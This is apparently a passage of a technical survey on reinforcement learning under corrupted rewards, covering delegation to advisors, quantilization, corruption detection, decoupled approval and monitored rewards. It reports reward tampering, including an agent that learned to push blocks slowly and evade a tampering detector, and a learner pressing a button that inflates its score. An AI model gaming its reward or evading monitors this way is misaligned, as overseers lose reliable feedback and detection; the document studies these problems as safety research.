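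Suppose the robot in the hall sees sparks behind the left door, but the advisor, watching from elsewhere, does not. Delegating could then lead the robot into a corrupt room it would have avoided on its own. Corollary 2 rules this out by assuming that the advisor never makes such a mistake.

Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers general environments, including those with hidden states. But it requires much more of the advisor, who has to be more likely to take the optimal action than any other action.

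## When only the advisor knows the reward and may itself be corrupted

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner never sees a reward. It knows neither the environment nor the reward, but it can delegate to an advisor that knows both. Each hypothesis now describes an environment, an advisor and a reward for every possible history. Because the reward can depend on the whole history, the environment may have hidden states. Kosoy describes the setting as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

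This learner receives no reward signal that could be corrupted. It learns about its goal only from the advisor, so corruption here means that the advisor becomes unreliable.

The learner also has to assume something about how its advisor chooses. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that we cannot infer what someone wants from observation alone if we don't know how rational they are. Kosoy therefore assumes that the advisor is rational in a particular way.

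### The soft maximizer

A soft maximizer tends to choose good actions, and the more an action would lose, the less likely it is to choose it. To make this precise, let t be the planning horizon, with γ = e^(−1/t), so that t is close to 1/(1 − γ). After a history h, let V(h) be the best value the learner can still attain, and Q(h, a) the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The action's loss is V(h) − Q(h, a). Kosoy's condition on the advisor's probabilities σ is

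σ(a | h) ≤ exp(−β × [V(h) − Q(h, a)]) × the probability of the advisor's most likely action

The number β measures how rational the advisor is. If β is 200, an action that loses 0.01 is at most about 14 percent (e^(−2)) as likely as the advisor's favorite action. For an action that loses 0.1, the limit is about two in a billion.

The advisor's most likely action must be optimal, since otherwise the formula would require that action's probability to be smaller than itself. The advisor in the two-lever example, who pulls the good lever one time in five and otherwise stays in the hall, therefore does not satisfy the formula for any positive β. A learner that sees rewards can work out that pulling the good lever is better than waiting, but a learner without rewards has to rely on what the advisor does most often.

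Kosoy's theorem also requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3) as the horizon t grows. An advisor can meet this condition by always being e times less likely to waste a round than to use it well. Wasting a round loses one unit of reward, or about 1/t of the value of the whole run, so this advisor has a β of about t, which is more than the theorem requires.

### How a soft maximizer avoids traps

Everitt, the first author of the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, asked in the comments how this advisor could keep the learner out of traps. A soft maximizer may take any action with some probability, including a fatal one. Kosoy replied that this probability goes to zero as the horizon grows, and gave an example with three actions:

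- Action 0 leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever.
- Action 1 gives a reward of 0 for one round and changes nothing else.
- Action 2 gives a reward of 1 for one round and changes nothing else.

Action 0 loses almost the entire value of the run, and action 1 loses about 1/t. Suppose β equals t^(3/4), which grows just a little faster than the theorem requires. (This choice and the resulting numbers are illustrative.)

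| Horizon t | β | Action 1 compared with action 2 | Action 0 compared with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.905 times as likely | about 10^(−434) times as likely |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.990 times as likely | about 10^(−434,294) times as likely |

As the horizon grows, the advisor becomes more careful about the trap but cares less about wasting a single round.

Everitt then asked why the learner wouldn't let the advisor choose every time. In this example, always delegating would waste nearly half of the rounds, because the advisor takes action 2 only 52.5 percent of the time at the shorter horizon and 50.25 percent at the longer one. A learner that learns which action is best can earn close to 1 per round. Kosoy added that designers could also penalize the learner for each delegation, which would require only a straightforward change to the proof.

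Suppose the learner knows that one action is fatal, one is useless and one is good, but not which is which, so it has six hypotheses. It delegates for a while, then always takes the action the advisor took most often. The action the advisor never takes is almost certainly the fatal one. Telling the other two apart takes longer, because the advisor takes them almost equally often. To pick the good one with 99 percent reliability, the learner needs about 2,200 delegations at the shorter horizon, which is 22 percent of it, and about 216,000 at the longer one, which is 0.2 percent.

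The learner delegates only at the beginning here because there is only one state outside the trap. In a larger environment, it may need advice again whenever it reaches a new state.

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Like the later algorithm, the one in this proof starts with N equally likely hypotheses and drops those that become too unlikely, here at a probability of t^(−1/3) or below. But instead of drawing one hypothesis and following it, the learner averages over all of them:

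1. For each action, calculate the average loss across the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.
2. If the smallest average loss is below 1/(β t^(1/3)), take that action.
3. Otherwise, delegate.

When the learner acts alone, it loses less than 1/(β t^(1/3)) per round on average. The discounted rounds add up to about t full rounds, so its total loss from acting alone is at most about t × 1/(β t^(1/3)) = t^(2/3)/β.

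Delegating also adds to the expected loss, because the advisor makes mistakes. The advisor takes an action that loses x with probability at most e^(−βx), so this action adds at most x × e^(−βx) to the expected loss. This product is largest when x is 1/β, so each delegation adds at most a multiple of 1/β.

The last step is to count the delegations. The learner delegates only if every action has an average loss of at least 1/(β t^(1/3)). The hypotheses must then differ on which actions are good, so they also give different predictions about the advisor. These predictions differ by at least order t^(−1/3), which is the loss threshold multiplied by β.

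The information in one observation grows with the square of such a difference, which is why a coin with half the bias takes four times as many tosses to detect. Each delegation therefore gives the learner information of at least order t^(−2/3). The learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so it delegates at most order t^(2/3) × ln N times. Each delegation loses order 1/β, so the delegations also lose order t^(2/3)/β in total.

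Both losses go to zero if β grows faster than t^(2/3), which is where the condition comes from. The proof also includes a loss of at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3) for the chance of dropping the correct hypothesis. This bound shrinks as t grows, regardless of β.

In a comment under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reader explains why the threshold contains t^(1/3). With a threshold of 1/(β t^c), acting alone would lose order t^(1 − c)/β and delegating would lose order t^(2c)/β. Raising c makes the threshold stricter, which reduces the first loss and increases the second. The two losses balance when 1 − c = 2c, so c is 1/3.

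If β grows in proportion to t, the regret shrinks as t^(−1/3). The total loss over n rounds is then of order n^(2/3), compared with n^(3/4) in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. The faster rate comes with a much stronger assumption about the advisor. The constants are again large. With three actions, six hypotheses and β equal to t, Kosoy's bound on the average regret falls below 1 only when the horizon exceeds about 48 million rounds.

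As in the later essay, the guarantee extends to an infinite list of hypotheses, though without a rate. Kosoy also proves that a learner which maximizes its expected reward succeeds, as long as it gives every hypothesis on the list a nonzero starting probability. Suppose such a learner gave one hypothesis a probability of 0.01 and had a regret of 0.5 there at every horizon. Its average reward would then always fall short by at least 0.005. This is impossible, because the average shortfall of the algorithm above tends to zero, and a learner that maximizes the average cannot do worse than that algorithm.

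### How much risk the learner takes

One of Everitt's two further objections was that if there is always some chance of an infinitely bad outcome, the learner will always prefer to ask. Kosoy answered that no outcome is infinitely bad in this framework, because the value of a run always lies between 0 and 1. A trap can reduce that value by at most 1, so the learner can accept a small enough chance of entering one.

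The other objection was that a learner with any positive chance of entering a trap must have regret proportional to the length of the run. Kosoy agreed that this is true of a fixed policy. If a policy has a 1 percent chance of entering a trap early on, it loses on average about 1 percent of the reward it could have earned, however long it runs. But here both the learner and the advisor have a different policy for each horizon. If the chance of a trap is 1 percent at a horizon of a million rounds and 0.1 percent at a billion, the loss grows only a hundredfold while the horizon grows a thousandfold.

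The theorem limits the learner's regret, but the learner may still be far more likely than its advisor to enter a trap. It acts alone whenever it expects to lose less than 1/(β t^(1/3)). A trap loses it about 1, so it may accept about that probability of entering one in each round. If t and β are both a million, this is one in 100 million per round, or about 1 percent over the horizon, while the advisor's chance of choosing the trap is at most e^(−1,000,000) per decision.

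It is also hard to see how a person could become more careful without limit. Suppose that someone is a million times less likely to choose a fatal action than their favorite one, regardless of the horizon. Their β is then at most about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. t^(2/3) reaches that value at a horizon of only about 50 rounds.

### An advisor with beliefs instead of knowledge

Kosoy says it is unrealistic to assume that the advisor knows the true environment, but notes that some assumption of this kind is necessary because no learner can avoid unknown traps without prior knowledge.

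A corollary therefore replaces the advisor's knowledge with beliefs. The advisor assigns a probability to each possible environment and is a soft maximizer relative to those beliefs. The learner must assume the beliefs are calibrated, so that, for example, things the advisor is 90 percent sure of are true 90 percent of the time. The learner's value then approaches that of the best policy given the advisor's beliefs.

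Suppose the advisor is 90 percent sure that the left room is good and the right room is a trap, and gives the reverse a 10 percent chance. If the learner has to choose a room at once, the best policy given these beliefs is to go left, which ends in a trap one time in ten. Kosoy shows that if the learner can safely find out which of the environments the advisor considers possible is real, it approaches the best attainable value in each of them.

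### Corruption as an avoidable event

A human advisor could become corrupted through a sabotaged channel, manipulation or replacement. Everitt and colleagues similarly consider supervisors who systematically choose badly in some situations. In a comment on his own related essay, Everitt wrote that one could model a person made irrational by drugs or propaganda in much the same way as a machine that misreads what the person does.

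Kosoy's definition doesn't distinguish among these causes. It treats corruption as an event that either has or hasn't happened by a given point in the history, and that stays in the past once it has happened. The event is avoidable if some policy, which may depend on the horizon, meets three conditions:

- Its regret tends to zero as the horizon grows.
- It avoids the event for a number of rounds D(t) that grows faster than t.
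- The probability that the event happens within those D(t) rounds tends to zero.

The learner can keep the advisor uncorrupted for a long time while giving up almost nothing. The policy doesn't have to avoid the event forever, because all the rounds after the first 10t make up only about 0.005 percent of the total weight.

Suppose the right room in the two-lever example contains an impostor who takes over the line to the advisor. This corruption is avoidable, because the robot can pull the left lever. But if an impostor will replace the advisor after a million rounds whatever the robot does, the corruption isn't avoidable, because the horizon eventually exceeds a million rounds.

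The advisor may behave in any way after corruption, but until then it must be a soft maximizer for an altered reward. This altered reward equals the true reward until corruption happens. From then on, it equals what the learner would earn by minimizing the true reward for the rest of the run. For example, if the worst possible conduct after corruption would earn 0.2 per round, the altered reward is 0.2 in every later round.

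The proof is much like the one that replaces corrupt states with a sink. After corruption, the altered reward no longer depends on what anyone does, so the advisor's unreliability doesn't matter and the ordinary theorem applies to the altered reward. The learner's true value is at least as high as its altered value, because it can't do worse than the worst possible policy. The best attainable values under the two rewards are nearly equal, because the event is avoidable. So a learner with little regret under the altered reward also has little regret under the true one.

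Kosoy calls this assumption "much too strong". By the time the advisor becomes corrupt, the learner may have learned enough to recognize the corruption and carry on without help. Even if it hasn't, it can usually do better than the worst possible policy by relying on its starting beliefs.

The loss the advisor has to assume can be much larger than the actual loss. Suppose the robot could cut the line to its advisor, after which an impostor would answer its requests. The robot has learned enough to ignore the impostor and earn 0.9 per round, compared with 1 if it leaves the line intact, so the actual loss is about 0.1. But if the worst possible conduct would earn 0, the advisor has to treat cutting the line as a loss of about 1. With β at 50, an advisor who went by the actual loss could be up to 0.7 percent as likely to cut the line as to take their favorite action. Kosoy's assumption lowers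 this limit to about 2 in 10^22.

### A loss for every action

A revised definition followed in November 2017, in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*. It works backwards from the advisor's behavior and gives each action an apparent loss L(h, a), chosen so that

σ(a | h) = exp(−β × L(h, a)) × the probability of the advisor's most likely action

The advisor's favorite action has an apparent loss of 0. If β is 200, an action half as likely as the favorite has an apparent loss of about 0.0035, which is ln 2 divided by 200. An action the advisor would never take has an infinite apparent loss.

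The condition on the advisor is that, for any policy the learner might follow, the expected discounted total of the apparent losses must be at least that of the actual losses, except for a shortfall that vanishes as the horizon grows. The total of the actual losses equals the policy's regret, so under this condition a policy with high regret can't look harmless to someone judging by the advisor's choices.

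Since only the totals matter, an advisor may underrate one mistake if they sufficiently overrate another that must come before it. Suppose the advisor's behavior becomes arbitrary in corrupt states, but the learner can reach those states only through an action the advisor would never take. Any policy that reaches a corrupt state already has an infinite apparent loss, so nothing the advisor does afterwards can violate the condition. This advisor resembles the locally sane advisor, who never leads the learner into a corrupt state.

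The apparent loss can be finite, because a policy's regret can never exceed 1. But the condition covers every policy, including one that performs as badly as possible after the advisor becomes corrupt. If corruption can make the advisor's behavior completely arbitrary, the advisor must be about as averse to corruption as under the original assumption. Kosoy called the original assumption too strong partly because the learner can carry on alone, and the new definition doesn't account for this ability either. Its main advantage is that it can describe an advisor who becomes worse but is still of some use.

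Otherwise, the theorem changes only in its regret bound, which gains one term for the vanishing shortfall. It still requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3).

### Partial corruption

Suppose that before corruption, each action's apparent loss is at least as large as its actual loss. After corruption, the apparent loss may be smaller than the actual loss by up to a fixed amount δ. The advisor still avoids serious mistakes but may treat an action that loses δ as harmless.

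Such errors can add up over the rest of the run, so the advisor must have been sufficiently averse to whatever led to the corruption. Let m be the last round before it begins. It is enough that, for every history that ends in corruption, the sum over rounds n = 0 to m of

e^(−n/t) × (L − [V − Q])

is at least δ × e^(−(m + 1)/t) / (1 − e^(−1/t)). (The inequality in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* lacks the inner brackets, but the argument needs them.) The sum measures how much the advisor overrated the losses of the actions that led to corruption. The other side is the discounted total of all the later errors, which is about δt if corruption begins early.

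In the following illustration, t is 1,000, β is 200, and a single early action corrupts the advisor but does no other harm. An actual loss of 0.001 corresponds to one wasted unit of reward.

| Reward the advisor may overlook in each round | δ | Later harm | Highest probability of the corrupting action, relative to the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 14 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2 in a billion |
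| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | about 10^(−87) |

An advisor can therefore take the corrupting action fairly often if doing so would make its judgment only slightly worse, but the permitted probability falls exponentially as the harm increases.

The aversion can also be spread over several actions. If the manipulation in the middle row of the table takes 50 small steps in successive rounds, the advisor needs an extra apparent loss of only about 0.002 at each step, so they can be about two thirds as likely to take each step as to take their favorite action. If corruption does not occur until 3,000 rounds after the learner's first move towards it, discounting reduces the later harm from 0.1 to about 0.005, and an extra apparent loss of that size on the first move is enough.

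The formula helps only when the advisor's errors are small compared with a single round's reward. In the three-action example, an error of 1/t is enough to hide the difference between the useless action and the good one. A learner that relied on such an advisor could waste every round without any apparent loss, and its regret would be nearly 1. At a horizon of 1,000 rounds, a δ of 0.0001 is a tenth of 1/t, but at 10,000 rounds it equals 1/t. If δ stays fixed as the horizon grows, even a slightly corrupted advisor can eventually do as much harm as one that behaves arbitrarily.

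## Other ways to learn from corrupted rewards, and what each assumes

Kosoy's guarantees all need an advisor who avoids corruption. Other methods get around the impossibility result without such an advisor by using reports about rewards in other states, random choice, sudden jumps in the reward, or feedback about actions the learner did not take. Each method makes its own assumptions, and most let the learner enter corrupt states.

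### Hearing about a reward from another state

Everitt and colleagues define a version of their model with decoupled feedback. In each round, the learner receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which need not be the state it is in. In some states, the learner may get no information about certain others. Reports received in an uncorrupt state are always true, while those received in a corrupt state may be false.

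This helps in their example with two states, at most one of which is corrupt. An ordinary learner that observes a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in the other cannot tell whether both are true. Suppose instead that the learner receives a report on both states from each state, and both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If the reports were false, both states would have to be corrupt, but at most one is, so the reports must be true.

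The learner was lucky that the reports agreed. If it had received (0, 1) in the first state and (1, 1) in the second, it could have inferred that one of them was corrupt but not which. With a report from a third state, it could identify the false report because the two true ones would agree.

Theorem 19 generalizes this. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt and the learner can get from any state to any other. It can then learn every true reward in a finite expected number of rounds if, for each state, at least one of the following holds:

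- The learner can hear about that state's reward in a state known to be safe.
- The learner can hear about it in more than 2q different states.

In the second case, at most q of the reports are false, so most are true. If five states may be corrupt, the learner needs reports from at least eleven.

In the proof, the learner collects the reports by moving at random until it has received every report available in each state. The proof's bound on how long this takes is very loose. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, it is about 8 × 10¹⁶ rounds. Once the learner knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary learning problem. Theorem 20 shows that under the same conditions, a Bayesian learner that maximizes expected true reward has a regret per round that tends to zero. This learner is one of the two that can fail almost completely when they see only their own rewards.

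Whether a source of feedback meets these conditions depends on where the learner can receive it and which states it covers:

- A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the learner is back in the laboratory, where the designers have made sure that nothing distorts the evaluation. This meets the first condition.
- Stories, such as news reports and novels, can describe almost any state, and the learner can hear them in many places. This can meet the second condition, even if in some corrupt state the learner hears only stories about its own greatness.
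- A person's actions mostly reveal the value of states the learner could reach within a few steps. Too few states may therefore provide information about any given one.
- The learner's own rewards qualify only if there is no corruption at all.

The first two sources qualify only if the corruption depends on where the learner is, not on what the report is about. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor. But suppose a supervisor wrongly believes that a robot standing in the shower is cleaning the house. The robot will receive the same false evaluation wherever it is when it asks, so a majority vote will confirm the error. Everitt and colleagues suggest analyzing such errors under different assumptions.

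Decoupled feedback works well in the two-lever example. Suppose, for illustration, that in each round in the hall the robot receives a true report on one of the three states, chosen at random. It can work out which room is genuine from a report on either one, so its regret is only about 0.0025 with γ at 0.99. Theorem 19 excludes the locking doors, but they do no harm here because the robot can collect all the reports it needs before it leaves the hall.

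But the reports only concern rewards. If the robot did not know which lever opened which door, it could lock itself in the room on the right even if it knew that the left room was genuine.

### Choosing at random among good states

Quantilization, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, needs no extra information. The learner first visits every state. It then picks one at random from the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays.

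Theorem 23 assumes what Theorem 16 granted the learner: few corrupt states, common high rewards, free movement, and the ability to stay anywhere. If at most q of n states are corrupt and δ is set to 1 − √(q/n), the long-run regret per round is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the threshold δ is about 0.968. Because high rewards are common, about 32 or more states meet this threshold, and at most one of them is corrupt. The learner therefore has at least a 97 percent chance of choosing a state with a true reward of 0.968 or more, so its average true reward is at least 0.94. A higher threshold would raise the reward in the uncorrupt states that meet it, but fewer states would qualify, so the learner would be more likely to choose the corrupt one.

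With two corrupt states out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.09, whereas the Bayesian learners in Theorem 16 can have a regret of 0.999. Random choice helps because the learner doesn't always choose the same state. But the bound weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common, rising to 0.19 if 1 percent of the states are corrupt and 0.75 if a quarter are.

Everitt and colleagues tested the method on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile instead of a goal tile worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million rounds, with the standard deviation over 100 runs. The last column is a calculation of what a learner would earn by picking at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

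| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.05 ± 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.74 ± 0.35 | 0.67 ± 0.39 | 0.77 ± 0.32 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer's results vary widely between runs because it chooses once and stays. In some runs it earns nearly 0.9 per round and in others almost nothing. A designer who runs it only once gets one of these outcomes, not the average.

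The results for one goal tile are also puzzling. Only the goal and the corrupt tile clear any of the three thresholds, so the choice of threshold should make no difference, yet the true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.05 as δ rose. Everitt and colleagues do not explain this. Their program may have differed from the definition. Theorem 23 does not cover this grid, because it requires at least half of the states to have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and only one tile in 25 does.

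What the learner randomizes over also matters. Suppose one action leads to a genuine state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. A learner that sometimes picks a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A quantilizer with a threshold of one half chooses randomly between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it picks the genuine state half the time.

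Often a learner cannot earn a high reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues also define a quantilizer that chooses among policies, favoring those that collect their reward from many states. Its guarantee can be much weaker, because a policy that spends most of its time traveling gets little reward from any one state. They call the method impractical because it must estimate the value of every policy that assigns fixed probabilities to the actions in each state.

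In the boat race, they expect that a quantilizer could choose from a wide range of winning policies by giving up only about 20 percent of the observed reward. Quantilization doesn't help in the two-lever example, because half of the states with an observed reward of 1 are corrupt, so a random pick has a 50 percent chance of being corrupt. The robot could not visit both rooms first anyway.

### Looking for sudden jumps in the reward

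A corrupt state may give itself away if its reward is out of line with the rewards around it. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the designers can supply a distance between any two states. Say that two states clash if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. The method then makes three assumptions:

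- At least one state is uncorrupt.
- The true rewards of any two states never differ by more than the distance between them.
- Each corrupt state clashes with the uncorrupt states more than any uncorrupt state clashes with all the others. One can measure this by counting the clashes or by adding up their sizes.

The algorithm ranks the states by how much they clash with the rest. It goes down the list, marking each state as corrupt, until it reaches one that does not clash with any unmarked state. Under the three assumptions, it marks exactly the corrupt states.

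In one of their test grids, the reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges. The tiles in two corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. Each corrupt corner is one step from a tile with a reward of 7, so the observed rewards differ by 4 over a distance of 1. After marking a corner as corrupt, the learner replaces its reward with the lowest value that the uncorrupt tiles allow. The neighboring tile's reward of 7 means the corner's reward must be at least 7 − 1 = 6, which is its true reward.

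Mancuso and colleagues prove that the learner finds an optimal policy this way if some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states. Kosoy's definition of local sanity similarly requires that some near-optimal action always leads to another uncorrupt state.

In the experiment, a learner that treated the observed rewards as true collected an observed reward of 73 per episode but a true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm, it collected a true reward of 64, as much as a learner trained on the true rewards, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes. It also reached 64 in a second grid, where the proof did not apply because the best route had to cross a corrupt tile.

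The method depends on the designers choosing a distance that reflects how quickly the true reward can change. It would fail in the two-lever example, which shows that very large corruption can leave no jump to detect. The true reward is 0.5 in the hall and 0 in the corrupt room, so the distance between them must be at least 0.5. The corrupt room's observed reward of 1 also differs from the hall's by 0.5, so it does not clash with the hall. It does not clash with the other room either, because both rooms have the same observed reward.

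### Feedback on an action the learner did not take

Decoupled feedback can also be about actions. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose supervisor scores individual actions. The supervisor considers each action's long-term consequences, so the learner only needs to find the highest-scoring action in each state.

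In each round, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. It then updates its policy using only the score for the action it asked about.

Suppose the learner can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to any score the learner receives. If the learner always asks for a score for the action it takes, it observes 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. Now suppose it chooses the action to ask about and the action to take independently, picking each option half of the time. Whichever action it asks about, it has pressed the button in half of the rounds, which adds 5 to the score on average. It therefore observes an average of 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so it learns to work.

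The proof uses the same idea. It assumes that the corruption adds an amount that depends on the action taken and not on the action asked about, so it raises the average score of every action asked about equally and cancels out of the comparison. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails, for example, if an action persuades the supervisor to approve of that same action. The proofs also assume that the supervisor's scores are accurate, but a supervisor may struggle to judge an action whose results they never see.

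The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each score as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The scores came from a program trained on the true rewards, not from people.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Observed rewards, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
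| Scores for the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Scores for the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled scores, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled scores, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with scores for single actions. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to seek out blocks to move, but it may move those in its path. Decoupling further reduced the moving of blocks. Uesato and colleagues caution that each part's contribution probably depends on the task.

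An agent may learn to evade any method that tries to spot corruption, as one did with the tampering detector. The detector, a neural network trained on examples of tampering, ended 98 percent of episodes when tested on an agent that had learned without it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off.

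Decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper but does not stop the learner from trying a harmful action. In the two-lever example, a robot that starts by choosing levers at random may pull the wrong one in the first round while asking about the other. Uesato and colleagues also describe a version in which the supervisor scores each action before the agent takes it and can block it. This would protect the robot, as delegation does, but they consider it impractical.

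### When rewards are missing and not false

Related research deals with rewards that the learner sometimes cannot see. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. The model therefore includes a monitor, a separate process that determines which rewards the robot sees. The robot can influence the monitor, for example by switching on a sensor.

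Parisi and colleagues allow for monitors that alter the reward, but their guarantees assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. With one, the shower's sensor would go blank instead of reading 1. This problem is much easier because the learner can detect which rewards are missing.

A learner that cannot see some rewards still has to decide what to assume about them. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which a learner must press a button, which carries a penalty, before it can see what two coins are worth. A learner that assumes the best about unseen rewards rates both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one and never finds out that the other is worth more.

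Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, present a learner that uses some episodes to look for rewards it has never seen. In the others, it assumes that any reward it still has not seen is as low as possible. They prove that in all but a limited number of rounds, the learner's policy is close to the best one for that worst case. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest chance of seeing a reward that is visible at all. The learner did better than the strongest earlier method on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about as well on the other five.

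This pessimism resembles Kosoy's sink, which treats corrupt states as worth nothing. But the guarantee compares policies from the learner's current state, so it doesn't count earlier damage, such as falling into a trap.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses neural networks to predict unseen rewards from visible ones. With this method, a plant-watering robot can do nearly as well as possible in some environments where it never sees certain rewards. Because the predictions can be wrong, the paper also proposes a cautious version that trains several reward models and plans for the average of the worst few. Both versions assume that visible rewards are true. If a few false rewards got into the training data, the network could spread the error to states whose own rewards are not corrupted.

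### Exploration or an advisor

The methods differ most in what the learner has to do before it can act well.

| Method | Extra information | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Does the learner visit corrupt states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | Reports on other states' rewards | No traps; each state reported from a safe state or from more than 2q states | Regret per round tends to zero | Yes, while exploring |
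| Quantilization | None | No traps; few corrupt states; high rewards common; learner can stay anywhere | Regret per round at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))² | Yes, and it may settle in one |
| Detecting jumps | A distance between states | Smooth true rewards; corrupt states stand out; an optimal policy avoids them | Finds an optimal policy | Yes, to compare their rewards |
| Decoupled approval | Scores for actions not taken | Accurate scores; corruption adds the same amount whatever the question | Learns the supervisor's preferred actions | Yes, while learning |
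| Monitored rewards | Which rewards are missing | Visible rewards are true | Nearly the best worst-case policy after limited errors | Rewards are never false |
| Delegation | The advisor's choices | Locally sane advisor; true environment among the hypotheses; hypotheses agree on uncorrupt rewards | Regret tends to zero, even with traps | Almost never |

Decoupled feedback and quantilization, as Everitt and colleagues analyze them, let the learner explore everything. Both theorems have to exclude traps because a learner that visits a corrupt state must be able to leave after a few rounds and use what it has learned. Delegation allows traps, including corrupt states the learner can't leave, because the learner waits for evidence that an action is safe before taking it. But delegation needs an advisor who already knows enough to avoid corruption, whereas quantilization doesn't need a person.

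Delegation is close to decoupled feedback. When the advisor pulls the left lever in the hall, the robot learns something about the left room without being in it. Everitt and colleagues regard evidence from a person's actions as a borderline case because it covers only nearby states. That is enough for a delegating learner, which starts in an uncorrupt state and needs to know only whether the next step is safe. After that step, it is in another uncorrupt state and can ask again.

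## How far a real advisor can be trusted to steer clear of corruption

A delegating learner can ask for help at every step, but this protects it only if the advisor really does avoid corruption. The guarantee in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* rests on three premises:

- The advisor never leads the learner from an uncorrupt state into a corrupt one.
- The true hypothesis is on the learner's list.
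- A learner that does only what its advisor might do is safe.

### An advisor who sometimes pulls the wrong lever

Kosoy called the definition of a locally sane advisor "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The definition allows the advisor no mistakes that lead to corruption, but people make mistakes.

The two-lever example shows what a small error rate costs. Suppose that in each round the advisor pulls the good lever with probability 0.2, pulls the bad lever with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays in the hall. (These numbers are illustrative.) The learner's hypotheses still describe an advisor who never pulls the bad lever, so the learner delegates until the advisor pulls one and then trusts the result. The first pull is wrong with probability

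0.01 / (0.2 + 0.01) = 1/21, or about 4.8 percent

After a wrong pull, the robot sits in the corrupt room and reads a reward of 1. It has also ruled out the correct hypothesis. Unlocking the door would not help, because the robot now treats the room as genuine and has no reason to leave.

| γ | Regret with a faultless advisor | Regret with this advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
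| 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.048 |

As γ approaches 1, the regret with this advisor tends to 1/21 instead of zero.

The designers could include the advisor's errors in the hypotheses, but with the current algorithm, this makes things worse. If every hypothesis gives the advisor a 1 percent chance of pulling the bad lever, both levers pass the test for acting without advice. The robot then draws a hypothesis at random, pulls the lever that is best under it, and ends up in the corrupt room half the time.

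Part of the trouble is that the advisor's choice takes effect at once. If the advisor could name a lever without pulling it, and the robot waited until one lever was two votes ahead, the chance of a wrong choice would fall to 1 in 401. With γ at 0.999, the regret would fall from 0.049 to about 0.007, even counting the delay from voting. But this only works for accidental slips, because an advisor who is mistaken about which room is genuine will name the same wrong lever every time.

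Even so, a learner can be much safer than a fallible advisor. In one version of the example, the genuine room sends the robot back to the hall after each round and the corrupt room locks. If the advisor made every decision, the robot would get stuck in the corrupt room after about 120 rounds on average. The learner runs this risk only until the first pull. In 20 cases out of 21, that pull identifies the good lever, and the learner never has to ask the advisor again.

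Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with the mentor, so the mentor doesn't have to be faultless. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and want the learner's product to come close to the mentor's. But a mentor with a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 100 rounds has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it in all of them, so a learner that does nearly as well may still be very dangerous.

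### Catastrophes the advisor cannot prevent

Kosoy relaxed the first premise in November 2017, in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*. The essay describes a disaster that may strike in any round until someone prevents it. Every delay loses some long-run value, so a locally sane advisor has to take the best preventive action immediately, and an advisor who could do that would have little need for the learner.

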